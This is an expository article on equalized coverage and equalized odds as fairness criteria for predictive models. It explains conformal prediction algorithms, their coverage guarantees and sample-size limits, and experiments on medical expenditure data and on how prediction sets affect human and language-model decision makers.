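# Emmanuel Candès and coauthors on fairness: equalized coverage and equalized odds

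## What the two fairness criteria ask, and why the authors treat them differently

Equalized coverage and equalized odds are statistical criteria of fairness for predictive models, such as those that estimate whether a borrower will repay a loan or what grades an applicant will earn at university. Emmanuel Candès, a mathematician and statistician at Stanford University, coauthored a paper on each, both published in 2020. Yaniv Romano, Rina Foygel Barber, Chiara Sabatti and Candès introduced equalized coverage in *With Malice Towards None*, a preprint released in August 2019. The Harvard Data Science Review published it in April 2020 as *With Malice Toward None*. In June 2020 Romano, Stephen Bates and Candès posted *Achieving Equalized Odds by Resampling Sensitive Attributes*, which gives a way to train and test models for equalized odds. They presented it at the machine learning conference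 NeurIPS later that year.

Both papers start from the problem that a model can work well on average and badly for some of the people it is used on. Training usually minimises the error over a whole data set, so a group that supplies most of the data has the most influence on the model. Romano, Barber and colleagues give two examples in their March 2020 text. Commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph did better on men than on women and better on lighter skin than on darker. In genetics, most studies have recruited people of European descent, and the resulting risk predictions are more accurate for Europeans. They also intend their method for differences between groups that have nothing to do with prejudice, such as the rate of Tay-Sachs disease, which is about 100 times higher in infants of Ashkenazi Jewish ancestry than in other infants.

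### Equalized odds and demographic parity

Y is the true outcome, Ŷ is the model's prediction, and A is the sensitive attribute, such as race or sex, that defines the groups. Demographic parity requires Ŷ to be independent of A. A lender that satisfies it approves the same share of applicants in every group, regardless of how many in each group would repay their loans.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) repeats two objections to demographic parity that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had made earlier. A lender can satisfy demographic parity by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each group. This can happen without ill will when the lender has little data on one group. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor if the groups repay at different rates.

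Their alternative was equalized odds: Ŷ must be independent of A given Y. When the outcome and the prediction are both yes or no, this comes to

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 1 and for y = 0.

With y = 1, the equation makes the true positive rates equal across groups (the share of repayers whom the lender approves), and with y = 0, the false positive rates (the share of defaulters whom it approves). A perfect predictor always satisfies both conditions. Hardt and colleagues call the weaker requirement, with only the y = 1 equation, equal opportunity.

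A hypothetical lender has two groups of 100 borrowers each. In both groups, its model approves 80% of the borrowers who would repay and 10% of those who would not.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who would repay | 50 | 20 |
| Repayers approved | 40 | 16 |
| Defaulters approved | 5 | 8 |
| All approvals | 45 | 24 |
| Share of approved borrowers who repay | 89% | 67% |

The lender's decisions satisfy equalized odds exactly, but they violate demographic parity because the lender approves 45 people in Group 1 and 24 in Group 2. An approval is also a much better sign of repayment in Group 1 than in Group 2.

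The last row follows from Bayes' rule. Among approved borrowers, the odds of repayment are the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, times the odds of repayment in the whole group. The ratio of the rates is 80/10 = 8 in both groups. The odds in the whole group are 50 to 50, or 1, in Group 1 and 20 to 80, or 1/4, in Group 2. The odds among approved borrowers are therefore 8 to 1 in Group 1 and 2 to 1 in Group 2. Changing the model does not change how many people in a group repay (the base rate), so a model that satisfies equalized odds and makes some bad loans can equalize the last row only if the base rates are equal. Requiring demographic parity does not help, because Group 2 contains only 20 repayers. If the lender approves 45 people there, at least 25 of the loans go bad.

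Alexandra Chouldechova proved the general version of this in 2017. If base rates differ, a model that makes mistakes cannot have equal error rates and equally trustworthy predictions in every group. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a companion result for risk scores. As Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, summarise it, three properties cannot hold together outside trivial cases:

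- calibration, meaning that people with the same score have the outcome equally often in every group;
- equal average scores across groups among people who have the outcome;
- equal average scores across groups among people who do not.

The conflict had already become public in 2016, when ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a commercial score for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, had a higher false positive rate for black defendants than for white ones. Its developers relied on a different row of the table, answering that its predictions were equally trustworthy for both groups.

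### Coverage

A prediction set is a range of values, or a list of labels, that a model gives instead of a single answer. It might be a grade average between 3.2 and 3.9 for a student, or "repays", "defaults" or both for a borrower. Coverage is the probability that the set contains the true outcome.

Marginal coverage is an average over the whole population, and it can hide a lot. Sets that cover 92% of one group of 900 people and 72% of another group of 100 have a marginal coverage of 90%. Equalized coverage rules this out by requiring

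P(Y ∈ C(X, A) | A = a) ≥ 90% for every group a,

where X is what the model knows about the person, C(X, A) is the prediction set and 90% stands for whatever level the user picks. Romano, Barber and colleagues reach it by sizing the sets on held-out data, separately for each group.

The invented lender's model satisfies equalized odds exactly but fails equalized coverage at the 90% level. It gives the right label to 85 people in Group 1 (40 repayers approved, 45 defaulters refused) and to 88 in Group 2. If each label is treated as a prediction set containing one outcome, coverage is 85% in Group 1 and 88% in Group 2, which is unequal and below 90% in both. To reach 90%, the lender has to answer "repays or defaults" for some borrowers, in effect admitting that it cannot tell. Equalized coverage does not limit how often each group gets that answer.

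### Prediction apart from policy

Equalized coverage is a requirement on the information that reaches a decision maker. It leaves open who gets the loan, and Romano, Barber and colleagues wanted it that way. They list four problems with criteria that demand parity between groups:

- It is usually unclear how to build a model that satisfies them from a finite sample, above all when the outcome is continuous.
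- The criteria conflict.
- The right one depends on the context. Equal true positive rates for Tay-Sachs would clash with accurate predictions, because the disease is so much rarer outside one group.
- Enforcing them can harm the people they are meant to protect.

The fourth charge comes from Corbett-Davies and Goel, who were also at Stanford. They hold that one should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then apply one cut-off to everybody. A court should detain a defendant when the risk of a violent crime exceeds the cost of detention divided by the value of preventing the crime. The cut-off is 50% if prevention is worth twice the cost of detention, 25% if it is worth four times the cost, and 10% if it is worth ten times. A defendant with a 20% risk would be released under the first two cut-offs and detained under the third. Choosing among the cut-offs is a policy decision,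 separate from the statistical work of estimating the risk.

They tested parity on COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, where the police had rearrested 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. If 25% is the right risk cut-off for detention, the least harmful way to equalize false positive rates is to use cut-offs of 17% for white defendants and 31% for black defendants. (One sentence of the paper reverses these two numbers, but its explanation only works in this order.) Some white defendants would then go to jail at risks that society had judged acceptable, and black communities would live with more high-risk releases, since in most violent crimes the victim knows the offender.

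Another way to equalize the false positive rates is to make the scores of black defendants less accurate. Corbett-Davies and Goel measured accuracy by how often a randomly chosen reoffender scores higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, where guessing would give 50%. The false positive rates became equal only when this figure fell from 76% to 57% for black defendants.

This is a strong case against treating equal error rates as a goal in themselves, provided that the risk estimates are right. Corbett-Davies and Goel concede that they may not be, because police arrest black and white people at different rates for the same minor offences, so a model trained on arrests can overstate the risk of black defendants. Both of Candès's criteria have the same problem, since equalized odds compares people with the same recorded Y, and a prediction set covers the recorded Y. If the records are skewed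 in one group, a model can satisfy either criterion and still be unfair.

Candès also took this position in a seminar talk, *Conformal Prediction in 2020*. He headed one slide "Data ethics 101" and told his audience to convey uncertainty, using the example of a predicted grade average of 3.62 followed by a plus-minus sign and a question mark. He recommended decoupling the statistical problem from the policy problem, credited Corbett-Davies and Goel, and granted that this went "somewhat against current thinking" in algorithmic fairness. On a later slide, he said analysts should not confuse data analysis with a decision rule, because their job is "to empower the user, not to play God". He also called data analysis non-neutral on that slide, which makes the separation less clean than it sounds, because somebody still has to choose the groups and the coverage level, and decide that coverage is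 what to equalize.

### The case against equalized odds, and the case for using it anyway

In the August 2019 preprint, Romano, Barber and colleagues left any comparison with other fairness criteria to a future publication. By March 2020 they had added an objection to equalized odds. They wrote that it makes both kinds of error equally common in every group, so the algorithm has to change its predictions in at least one group, which "may be far from desirable and would not treat individuals equitably."

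For example, suppose the lender's model were instead more accurate in Group 1, approving 90% of repayers and 5% of defaulters, than in Group 2, where it approved 80% and 10%. Hardt and colleagues showed how to equalize these rates without retraining the model, by changing some decisions at random. The lender would turn down 2 of every 17 Group 1 applicants it had meant to approve and approve 1 of every 17 it had meant to refuse, bringing Group 1 to exactly 80% and 10%. This would make predictions worse for Group 1 without improving them for Group 2.

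Hardt and colleagues still see a benefit in this. If poor predictions for one group cost the lender money across all groups, the lender has a reason to collect better data on that group. Corbett-Davies and Goel doubt this argument, because different base rates normally produce different false positive rates even when the data on both groups are good.

Three months after making the objection, Romano and Candès were working with Bates to train models towards equalized odds. Their method adds a training penalty, computed by comparing the real sensitive attributes with artificial ones. Romano, Bates and Candès justify it on the grounds that modern flexible methods often find many prediction rules with practically the same accuracy. If one of those rules comes close to equalized odds, choosing it sacrifices little accuracy. They also see equalized odds as a safeguard against later misuse. If a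 model predicts use of medical care, equalized odds means that patients with the same true use face the same spread of predictions whatever their race.

They had two reservations about equalized odds, both already in the June preprint. First, forcing a model to satisfy it can lower the model's accuracy, and requiring it exactly "may force us to intentionally destroy information", as the random refusals in Group 1 do. Second, for regression (predicting a number) or for more than two classes, nobody knew how to certify that a model satisfies equalized odds or put a precise bound on the violation, so a model trained this way has no formal guarantee.

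So they recommend moving the model towards equalized odds as far as seems worthwhile, then reporting its predictions as sets with equalized coverage. This is more compatible with the March 2020 objection than it first appears, because Romano, Barber and colleagues objected to forcing both error rates to be equal across groups regardless of the consequences. They separated properties that one should require from those that are merely desirable, much as a statistician caps the false positive rate of a test and then hopes for high power. They required coverage and left the analyst free to prefer models that score well on other measures of fairness. They also allowed requirements on error rates, and for parole they thought it reasonable to cap the probability of denying freedom to a deserving person in every group.

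The combination addresses the two reservations less fully than Romano, Bates and Candès's word "alleviated" might suggest. The coverage guarantee is exact, but a model can meet it, with sets that cover 90% of every group, and still badly violate equalized odds. The sets also don't restore information that the penalty removed, though they make the loss visible because a less informative model needs larger sets.

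Applying the idea of equalized odds to the sets themselves creates another conflict. *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) proposes equal coverage among people with the same true outcome. In one of its experiments, sets built for equalized coverage covered about 65% of low-income men and 55% of low-income women. The paper also proves that its criterion and equalized coverage cannot both hold perfectly. Romano, Bates and Candès avoid this conflict only because they apply equalized odds to the predictions and equalized coverage to the sets.

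A NeurIPS reviewer of *Achieving Equalized Odds by Resampling Sensitive Attributes* (2020) doubted that people would be happy with uncertainty statements that hold only for a group as a whole, but admitted to knowing little of the fairness literature. The NeurIPS meta-review (2020) asked the authors to discuss the pros and cons of parity measures, including their own words of caution. For the conference version, they added a passage that places equalized odds among other ideas of fairness, including causal ones. They also warn that as "fair" training algorithms like theirs become easier to get, researchers may accept that a model is fair or ethical without enough scrutiny. A lender could truthfully advertise the model in the table as satisfying equalized odds even though a third of its approved borrowers in Group 2 would default.

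## How equalized coverage is achieved

Romano, Barber and colleagues use a model to produce initial prediction intervals, then correct them on held-out data, separately for each group. The correction uses split conformal prediction, which sizes prediction sets to guarantee coverage for any model if the held-out and new cases come from the same population. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed conformal prediction, and in 2003 they described the group-by-group form, which they called Mondrian. The 2020 paper proposed this form as a tool for fairness and combined it with conformalized quantile regression, which Romano and Candès had published with Evan Patterson in 2019.

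### The algorithm

The user picks α, the share of outcomes that the intervals may miss. For 90% coverage α is 0.1, and the steps are these:

1. Split the data at random into a training set and a calibration set.
2. On the training set, fit two functions of a person's features. The lower one estimates the value that 5% of such people's outcomes fall below, and the upper one the value that 95% fall below. Together they form the first guess. The analyst can fit them on everyone (joint training) or on each group alone (groupwise training).
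3. For each member of the group in the calibration set, compute a conformity score, max(lower − Y, Y − upper).
4. Sort the group's n scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. The paper calls this the (1 − α)(1 + 1/n)-th empirical quantile. Call it Q.
5. For a new member of the group, report the interval from lower − Q to upper + Q.

The score is the distance from the outcome to the nearer end of the first guess, positive if the outcome lies outside the guess and negative if it lies inside. Suppose the first guess for a student's grade average is 3.2 to 3.9. A student who ends up with 4.0 has a score of 0.1, and one who ends up with 3.5 has a score of −0.3. If Q is 0.15 for the student's group, the reported interval is 3.05 to 4.05. If the first guesses were too wide for the group, Q is negative and the correction narrows them.

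The same steps work with an ordinary model that predicts a single number. That number replaces both lower and upper, so the score becomes the absolute error and every interval in a group has the same length. Quantile functions let the length vary from person to person. For labels, Romano, Bates and Candès define the score as one minus the model's probability for the true label, and the prediction set contains every label whose score is at most Q.

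### The guarantee

Theorem 1 of the paper says that, for every group a,

1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X, A) | A = a) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The lower bound requires only exchangeable data, meaning that the joint distribution of the cases does not depend on their order. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable. The upper bound also requires distinct scores, because ties can raise coverage.

A new person's outcome lies between lower − Q and upper + Q exactly when that person's score is at most Q. The model learned from other people, so nothing distinguishes the new person from the group's n calibration people, and the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks among their scores and its own. It is among the k smallest, and so at most Q, with probability k/(n + 1). Since k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up, this probability is at least 1 − α, and the rounding adds less than 1/(n +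 1). This guarantee holds however good or bad the model is, but a bad model produces large scores, which make Q large and the intervals wide.

(Lemma 1, on which the theorem rests, has a misprint in both the August 2019 preprint and the March 2020 text. It gives the bounds as α and α + 1/(m + 1), where m is the number of calibration points. Taken literally, that would promise 10% coverage to a user who asked for 90%. The proof of the theorem uses the correct 1 − α.)

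### How many calibration points a group needs

For 90% coverage, the size of the group's calibration set matters as follows.

| Calibration points in the group | Score used as Q | Bounds from Theorem 1 | Standard deviation of true coverage | Chance that true coverage is below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 18th smallest | 90% to 95% | 6.5 points | 20% |
| 99 | 90th smallest | 90% to 91% | 3.0 points | 6% |
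| 999 | 900th smallest | 90% to 90.1% | 0.9 points | under 0.01% |

In all three rows 0.9(n + 1) is a whole number, so with distinct scores the coverage is exactly 90% on average, which is below the upper bound. The method needs at least nine points to give a useful interval. With eight points, 0.9(n + 1) is 8.1, which rounds up to 9, but there is no ninth score. Q is then infinite, and the interval is the whole number line, which covers every possible outcome.

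The last two columns show how much coverage varies from one calibration set to another. The theorem guarantees coverage only on average over all the calibration sets the analyst might have drawn, whereas a lender draws one set and uses it on thousands of applicants. When scores are continuous, the share of future scores that fall below the kth smallest of n calibration scores behaves like the kth smallest of n random numbers between 0 and 1. This share therefore follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. Its mean is k/(n + 1), as the theorem requires, and the two columns are calculated from its spread.

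Duchi (2025), in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, reaches a matching rule of thumb that, up to a constant factor, coverage strays from its target by √(α(1 − α)/n). That is 3.0 percentage points with 99 calibration points and 6.9 with 19. Duchi adds that n cases are not enough to estimate a given predictor's coverage more precisely than this. He also restates a simpler bound of Vovk's, by which coverage falls short by more than γ with probability at most e^(−2nγ²). Under that bound, an analyst would need about 600 calibration points per group to be 95% sure of at least 85% coverage, though the exact distribution gives 94% certainty with only 99.

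When a system is calibrated only once, equalized coverage is equal only in expectation. A group with 9,999 calibration points will almost certainly have coverage within one percentage point of 90%, but a group with 19 has a one in five chance of coverage below 85%. No one can tell from the intervals alone whether this has happened. Most of this risk falls on small groups, which the method is supposed to protect.

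### The medical expenditure study

Romano, Barber and colleagues tested the method on the 2016 Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, a US government data set. After they dropped incomplete records, the data covered 15,656 people and 139 features, including age, health status, insurance and race. They predicted a score for each person's use of medical services, such as visits to doctors and hospitals, on a logarithmic scale. The sensitive attribute was race, coded as white or non-white. They repeated the experiment on 40 random splits of the data, using 40% for training, 40% for calibration and 20% for testing.

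First they fitted a neural network that predicts a single number and looked at its errors. The prediction was at or above the true value for 51% of non-white people and 45% of white people. The errors were also more spread out for white people, with the middle 90% running from 1.25 below the prediction to 1.83 above it, compared with 1.04 below to 1.59 above for non-white people. An interval of the same length for everyone will therefore be too long for non-white people or too short for white people.

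They then compared several kinds of interval, all aimed at 90%:

| Method | Coverage, non-white | Coverage, white | Mean length, non-white | Mean length, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal | 92.0% | 87.1% | 2.907 | 2.907 |
| Group-wise conformal, joint model | 90.4% | 90.2% | 2.738 | 3.150 |
| Ordinary conformalized quantile regression | 90.5% | 89.4% | 2.530 | 3.081 |
| Group-wise quantile regression, joint model | 90.2% | 90.1% | 2.527 | 3.102 |
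| Group-wise quantile regression, separate models | 90.4% | 90.0% | 2.567 | 3.203 |

The group-wise methods achieved 90% coverage in both groups, as the theorem guarantees. These runs used a variant that limits misses to 5% at each end of the interval. It needs at least 19 calibration points to give a finite interval, and its upper bound on coverage is 1 − α + 2/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration points in the group. Each group had at least 2,400 calibration points, so the bound was less than a tenth of a percentage point above 90%.

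The third row is more surprising because ordinary conformalized quantile regression came within 0.6 percentage points of 90% coverage in both groups, even though it pools them for calibration and has no coverage guarantee for either. Race was among the features, so the quantile functions could already give white people longer intervals. The description of this method changed from "attains equalized coverage" in the August 2019 preprint to "almost attains" by March 2020. On these data, most of the improvement over ordinary conformal intervals came from modelling the spread of outcomes well. Calibrating by group added the guarantee and barely lengthened the intervals.

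Joint training gave shorter intervals than separate models for both groups, presumably because data from each group improved the predictions for the other. But all the intervals were long. If the logarithm is natural, a length of 2.527 means the top of the interval is about 12 times the bottom (after adding 1 to both scores), and a length of 3.102 means about 22 times.

The two 2020 papers give opposite counts for the racial groups in this data. The equalized coverage paper lists 9,640 non-white and 6,016 white people. In the supplement to their paper on equalized odds, which reuses the data, Romano, Bates and Candès list 9,640 white and 6,016 non-white people. Ordinary conformal intervals must cover about 90% of people overall. If the group with 92.0% coverage has 9,640 members, overall coverage is 90.1%. If it has 6,016, overall coverage is 89.0%, which is too low to be chance over 40 splits.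 The first paper's counts are therefore consistent with its coverage figures, and the supplement probably has the groups reversed. The first paper could still have swapped the two labels throughout, in which case the ordinary intervals covered white people too often.

### Unknown attributes and small intersections

The method requires the analyst to know each person's group, both in the calibration data and when making a prediction. The law sometimes forbids decision makers to know or use such attributes. Romano, Barber and colleagues respond that ignoring an attribute does not prevent discrimination, citing an example from Corbett-Davies and Goel. Women commit fewer violent crimes than men with similar records, so a risk score that ignores sex can overstate women's risk, and Wisconsin has adopted separate tools for women and men. This is a good argument for changing the rules, but it does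 not help an analyst who has no data on the attribute. Romano, Barber and colleagues left that case to further research.

The analyst must also fix the groups in advance, and the groups must not overlap. Someone who cares about several attributes has to calibrate on every combination of them, and each added attribute leaves fewer calibration points per combination. Six yes-or-no attributes make 64 combinations. If 1,000 calibration points are spread evenly over them, each combination has 15 or 16, and Q is the largest score in each.

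Leaving out the combinations also has a drawback, because it can hide differences in coverage. In *Conformal Prediction and the Many-Worlds of Fairness*, Broden, Simson and Kern (2026) built 900 versions of a model that predicts whether a newly unemployed person in Germany will stay out of work for more than a year. The versions differed in the type of model, the size and years of the training data, the features left out, the scaling, and whether the training data included non-Germans. Each version produced split conformal sets with a target coverage of 90% and no calibration by group. The median coverage was 91.0% for women and 91.1% for non-Germans, so a check on either attribute alone would have found nothing wrong. But it was 88.6% for non-German women and 92.7% for non-German men.

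Coverage also varied far more from version to version for the non-German groups than it did overall. Half of the 900 versions excluded non-Germans from training, which may explain some of this variation. Random forests and gradient boosting gave smaller prediction sets on average than linear models, but they covered non-German women less often. Choosing the version with the smallest sets would therefore have tended to select one that covered this group poorly.

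Calibrating separately on each of the four combinations of sex and nationality should repair most of this. There was enough data to do so, since the calibration set had 86,692 cases and even a combination with 2% of them would have over 1,700. A poor choice of model would then affect the size of a group's prediction sets but no longer their coverage. Group-wise calibration would not, however, correct for changes in the labour market between calibration and testing. Broden and colleagues calibrated on 2015 and tested on 2016, and they acknowledge that data collected over time may not be exchangeable. The median overall coverage was 91.2%, and with so many calibration cases, chance explains only about a tenth of a point of the excess over the target. A change in the labour market between the two years could explain the rest.

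### Overlapping groups

Vovk, and later Barber, Candès and two colleagues, proved that dividing people into ever smaller groups cannot give every individual a 90% guarantee without assumptions about the data. As Duchi states the result, if the features are continuous, a method that guaranteed such coverage for every distribution would have to return sets of infinite length at least 90% of the time for almost every person.

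In *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023) proposed a compromise between the two extremes. The analyst lists any finite number of groups, which may overlap, and each group gets its own adjustment. A person's threshold is the sum of the adjustments for the groups they belong to. For example, if the groups are women and non-Germans, a non-German woman's threshold is the sum of those two adjustments, so the method doesn't have to estimate a separate threshold from the few people in both groups.

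The adjustments come from quantile regression on the calibration scores. The fit minimises a total loss in which each score contributes 1 − α times its distance from its threshold if it lies above, and α times that distance if it lies below. At the minimum, raising or lowering one group's adjustment cannot reduce the loss, which is true only when about 10% of that group's scores lie above their thresholds. The fit also includes the new person, with a trial value for the unknown outcome. The prediction set consists of the trial values whose score is no higher than the threshold fitted with them. The exchangeability argument applies because the fit treats the new person in the same way as everyone else.

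Every listed group G then has coverage of at least 1 − α. If the scores are continuous, coverage is at most

1 − α + (number of groups)/((n + 1) × P(X ∈ G)),

where n now counts the whole calibration set. With 20 groups and 9,999 calibration points, a group with a tenth of the population has coverage between 90% and 92%. With 999 points the upper bound exceeds 100% and says nothing, although the lower one still holds. A randomised version of the method hits 90% exactly.

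Gibbs and colleagues compared this with a simpler method by Christopher Jung and colleagues, which runs the same regression without the new person. In simulations, the simpler method's coverage fell noticeably below its target when there was one adjustment for every 10 or 20 calibration points. Its guarantee is of a stronger kind, though, because it applies to the calibration set actually drawn, while the theorem of Gibbs and colleagues, like the 2020 theorem, averages over calibration sets.

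The method guarantees coverage only for the groups the analyst lists. In the German data, coverage was above 90% for women and for non-Germans, but below 90% for non-German women. An analyst who wants a guarantee for non-German women has to list them as a separate group. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to overlapping groups that depend on the true label as well as on the features. An analyst could then require 90% coverage among non-German women who actually stay unemployed for over a year, which is close to the equal coverage by outcome that *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* proposes.

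### Groups that nobody listed

In 2024 Yanfei Zhou and Matteo Sesia proposed using the data to choose the groups, on the grounds that a model usually fails only a few of them. According to *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the method scores each discrete feature by how poor the coverage is, picks the worst features one after another, and guarantees coverage for the groups those features define.

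Xu and colleagues object that examining one feature at a time can miss some badly served groups. They simulated psychiatric diagnoses that were hard to predict for "red" women and "blue" men and easy for everyone else. Women, men, red people and blue people each include as many hard cases as easy ones, so neither sex nor color alone reveals the problem. Their method trains a neural network to find a group with the lowest possible coverage, subject to a minimum size. It then draws several groups from the network's output, calibrates on each, and merges the resulting prediction sets with the ordinary one.

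In the simulation, this was the only method that covered the hard group at least 90% of the time at every sample size. Zhou and Sesia's method also reached 90% with 500 cases or more when Xu and colleagues set it to look for two features, but its sets were considerably larger. The new method also reached 90% on real data about nursery school applications, but Xu and colleagues had made one group in that data hard to predict by adding noise to its labels. Neither test therefore measures how often such hidden groups occur in practice.

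They also state a theorem that guarantees coverage for the learned groups. The simple ranking argument does not prove it, because the network chooses the groups using the outcomes of the calibration cases but not the new person's outcome. Learned groups may also be hard to describe in words, as Xu and colleagues partly concede. That makes them more useful for finding where a model fails than for assuring a particular group, such as non-German women, that the model's intervals are as reliable for them as for anyone else.

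## Whether equal coverage leads to equal benefit

Prediction intervals can have the same coverage in two groups but quite different lengths, as the medical expenditure intervals did for white and non-white people. In an August 2019 draft, Romano and colleagues suggested that intervals with both equal coverage and equal length might be "a landmark of truly 'fair' treatment". By March 2020 they had deleted that sentence and were cautioning readers against assuming that a fair procedure must produce intervals of equal length.

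Romano and colleagues thought the analyst should show the difference in interval length between groups and look for its cause. One group may have supplied too little data, or researchers may have spent years finding features that predict well for the other group. More data or better features would then shorten the longer intervals. But a larger sample can cost too much or intrude on privacy, and sometimes the outcome simply varies more in one group. The analyst can then equalize the lengths only by giving one group less precise intervals than the data allow. Romano and colleagues wanted users and policy makers to take part in that decision. They considered equal length desirable rather than essential, and thought nobody should pursue it "without a conscious evaluation of the associated costs".

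This position assumes that people who see a longer interval make good use of the warning. Romano and colleagues did not test that.

### The objection from set size

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when people use prediction sets to make decisions. They distinguish procedural fairness, which concerns how a method treats each group, from substantive fairness, which concerns how well each group does as a result. Equalized coverage is a form of procedural fairness. They use "disparate impact" to mean that the sets improve people's accuracy more for one group than for another.

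For example, suppose that two groups are equally large and that the model is more accurate for one (the easy group) than for the other (the hard group). Its first guess is right for 90% of the easy group and 70% of the hard group. Its top two guesses include the truth for 96% of the easy group and 84% of the hard group, and its top three include it for 90% of the hard group. Giving everyone two labels yields 90% coverage overall, but not in each group. To bring both groups to 90%, the analyst has to give the easy group one label and the hard group three. A person using these sets then gets a single answer for the easy group but must choose among three labels for the hard group.

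In an earlier experiment, Cresswell and three coauthors found that set size influences people's accuracy more than coverage does, and that people do best when the set contains a single label. Cresswell and colleagues therefore predicted that equalizing coverage would make the benefits less equal.

### The trials

They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance and recruited 600 people online. Each person did one of three tasks:

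- name the occupation of someone in a photograph shown for one second (20 options, with the people pictured grouped by age);
- name someone's occupation from a short biography (10 options, grouped by sex);
- name the emotion in a recorded phrase (8 options, grouped by the speaker's sex).

In each task, 50 people worked without help and 50 saw ordinary conformal sets, calibrated on all groups together. Another 50 saw group-wise sets, which equalize coverage across groups. The last 50 saw average-k sets, which apply one probability cut-off to all labels so that the sets contain k labels on average. The target coverage was 90% for all three kinds of set. Participants could choose a label outside the set. They learned the right answer after each question and earned a penny for each one they got right. Each person answered 50 questions, which gave 30,000 answers across all tasks.

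For group a, let p be the probability of a correct answer with sets and c the probability without them. The odds ratio is

OR(a) = [p/(1 − p)] / [c/(1 − c)].

An odds ratio of 1.4 means that the sets raised the odds of a correct answer by 40%. The maximum ratio of odds ratios is the highest odds ratio among the groups divided by the lowest. It equals 1 if every group benefits equally. Cresswell and colleagues estimated it with a regression that adjusts for question difficulty and accounts for each person having answered many questions.

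| Task | Sets | Coverage gap (points) | Gap in average set size (labels) | Maximum ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Ordinary | 11.4 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| Photographs | Group-wise | 2.6 | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| Photographs | Average-k | 5.8 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Biographies | Ordinary | 2.7 | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| Biographies | Group-wise | 0.0 | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| Biographies | Average-k | 3.3 | 0.01 | 1.34 |
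| Speech | Ordinary | 3.9 | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| Speech | Group-wise | 0.6 | 0.71 | 1.28 |
| Speech | Average-k | 2.8 | 0.12 | 1.02 |

In all three tasks, group-wise calibration had a smaller coverage gap than ordinary calibration, but a larger gap in set size and a higher maximum ratio. In the photograph task, the odds ratio under group-wise calibration was 1.37 for young people but 0.91 for older people and for people of unknown age. If these estimates are taken at face value, participants would have judged the last two groups more accurately without help.

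In the biographies task, by contrast, ordinary sets helped participants more with biographies of men (odds ratio 1.63) than of women (1.46), while group-wise sets helped them more with women (1.91) than with men (1.44). Equalizing coverage reversed the gap and widened it, but the smaller benefit hardly changed. Someone who cares most about the worst-served group would have little to object to here, but would object in the other two tasks, where the smallest odds ratio fell from 1.06 to 0.91 and from 1.34 to 1.12.

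Several estimates for photographs were not significant at the 5% level, including both values of 0.91. Older people appeared in only 6.5% of the test photographs, so each condition had about 160 answers about them. Cresswell and colleagues rely instead on the agreement between the three tasks. If the two methods were equally fair, group-wise sets would still have a one in eight chance of coming out worse in all three tasks.

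If participants were right about 70% of the time, a rough calculation puts the standard error of the ratio at about 12% for biographies and speech, and nearly 30% for young against older people in photographs. The ratios for biographies and speech, 1.33 and 1.28, are therefore two standard errors or slightly more above 1. The maximum ratio for photographs is also inflated because it is the largest of six comparisons between age groups. The trials are reasonable evidence that equalizing coverage can make benefits less equal, but weak evidence of how much.

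The conditions also differed in more than calibration, because Cresswell and colleagues tuned the conformity score separately for each method. In the speech task, the tuned penalty on labels ranked below third was 10.49 for ordinary sets and 0.43 for group-wise sets. The larger penalty limited ordinary sets to three emotions at most, which may itself have kept the two groups' set sizes similar.

### Equal set size as a remedy

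Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalizing average set size, or the frequency of single-label sets, instead of coverage. For each task and method, they compared the groups whose accuracy had improved most and least. The difference in improvement rose with the differences in set size and in the frequency of single-label sets, but it had no clear relation to the difference in coverage.

These comparisons cover only nine combinations of task and method, and one of them is a clear exception. For biographies, the average size of average-k sets differed by 0.01 labels between women and men, yet the maximum ratio was 1.34, about the same as with group-wise sets. Equal average size was not enough to make the benefits equal. Groups with the same average can still have different distributions of set sizes, for example if one group always gets two labels while the other gets one label half the time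 and three the other half.

An analyst can also equalize set sizes without helping anyone, for instance by adding wrong labels to the easy group's sets or by listing all 20 occupations every time. The maximum ratio does not reveal this problem, because it equals 1 when sets help nobody. Adding wrong labels to the easy group's sets is the kind of artificial loss of precision that Romano and colleagues warned about in 2020. If the analyst instead keeps the hard group's sets short, that group's coverage falls below the stated level, as it did in the invented example, where it was 84%.

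### Language models in place of people

In *Beyond Procedure*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), including Cresswell, replaced the human participants with language models so that they could compare more methods. They obtained 60,000 answers for as little as a dollar, while the 30,000 human answers had cost about £1,500. They reused the three tasks and added a fourth, predicting which of ten income brackets a person falls into, with groups defined by race.

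In the three shared tasks, the language models reproduced the order of the two methods but not the size of the difference between them. The table gives the maximum ratio on the scale used above.

| Task | People, ordinary sets | People, group-wise sets | Models, ordinary sets | Models, group-wise sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1.26 | 1.51 | 1.09 | 1.38 |
| Biographies | 1.12 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 1.08 |
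| Speech | 1.01 | 1.28 | 1.11 | 1.79 |

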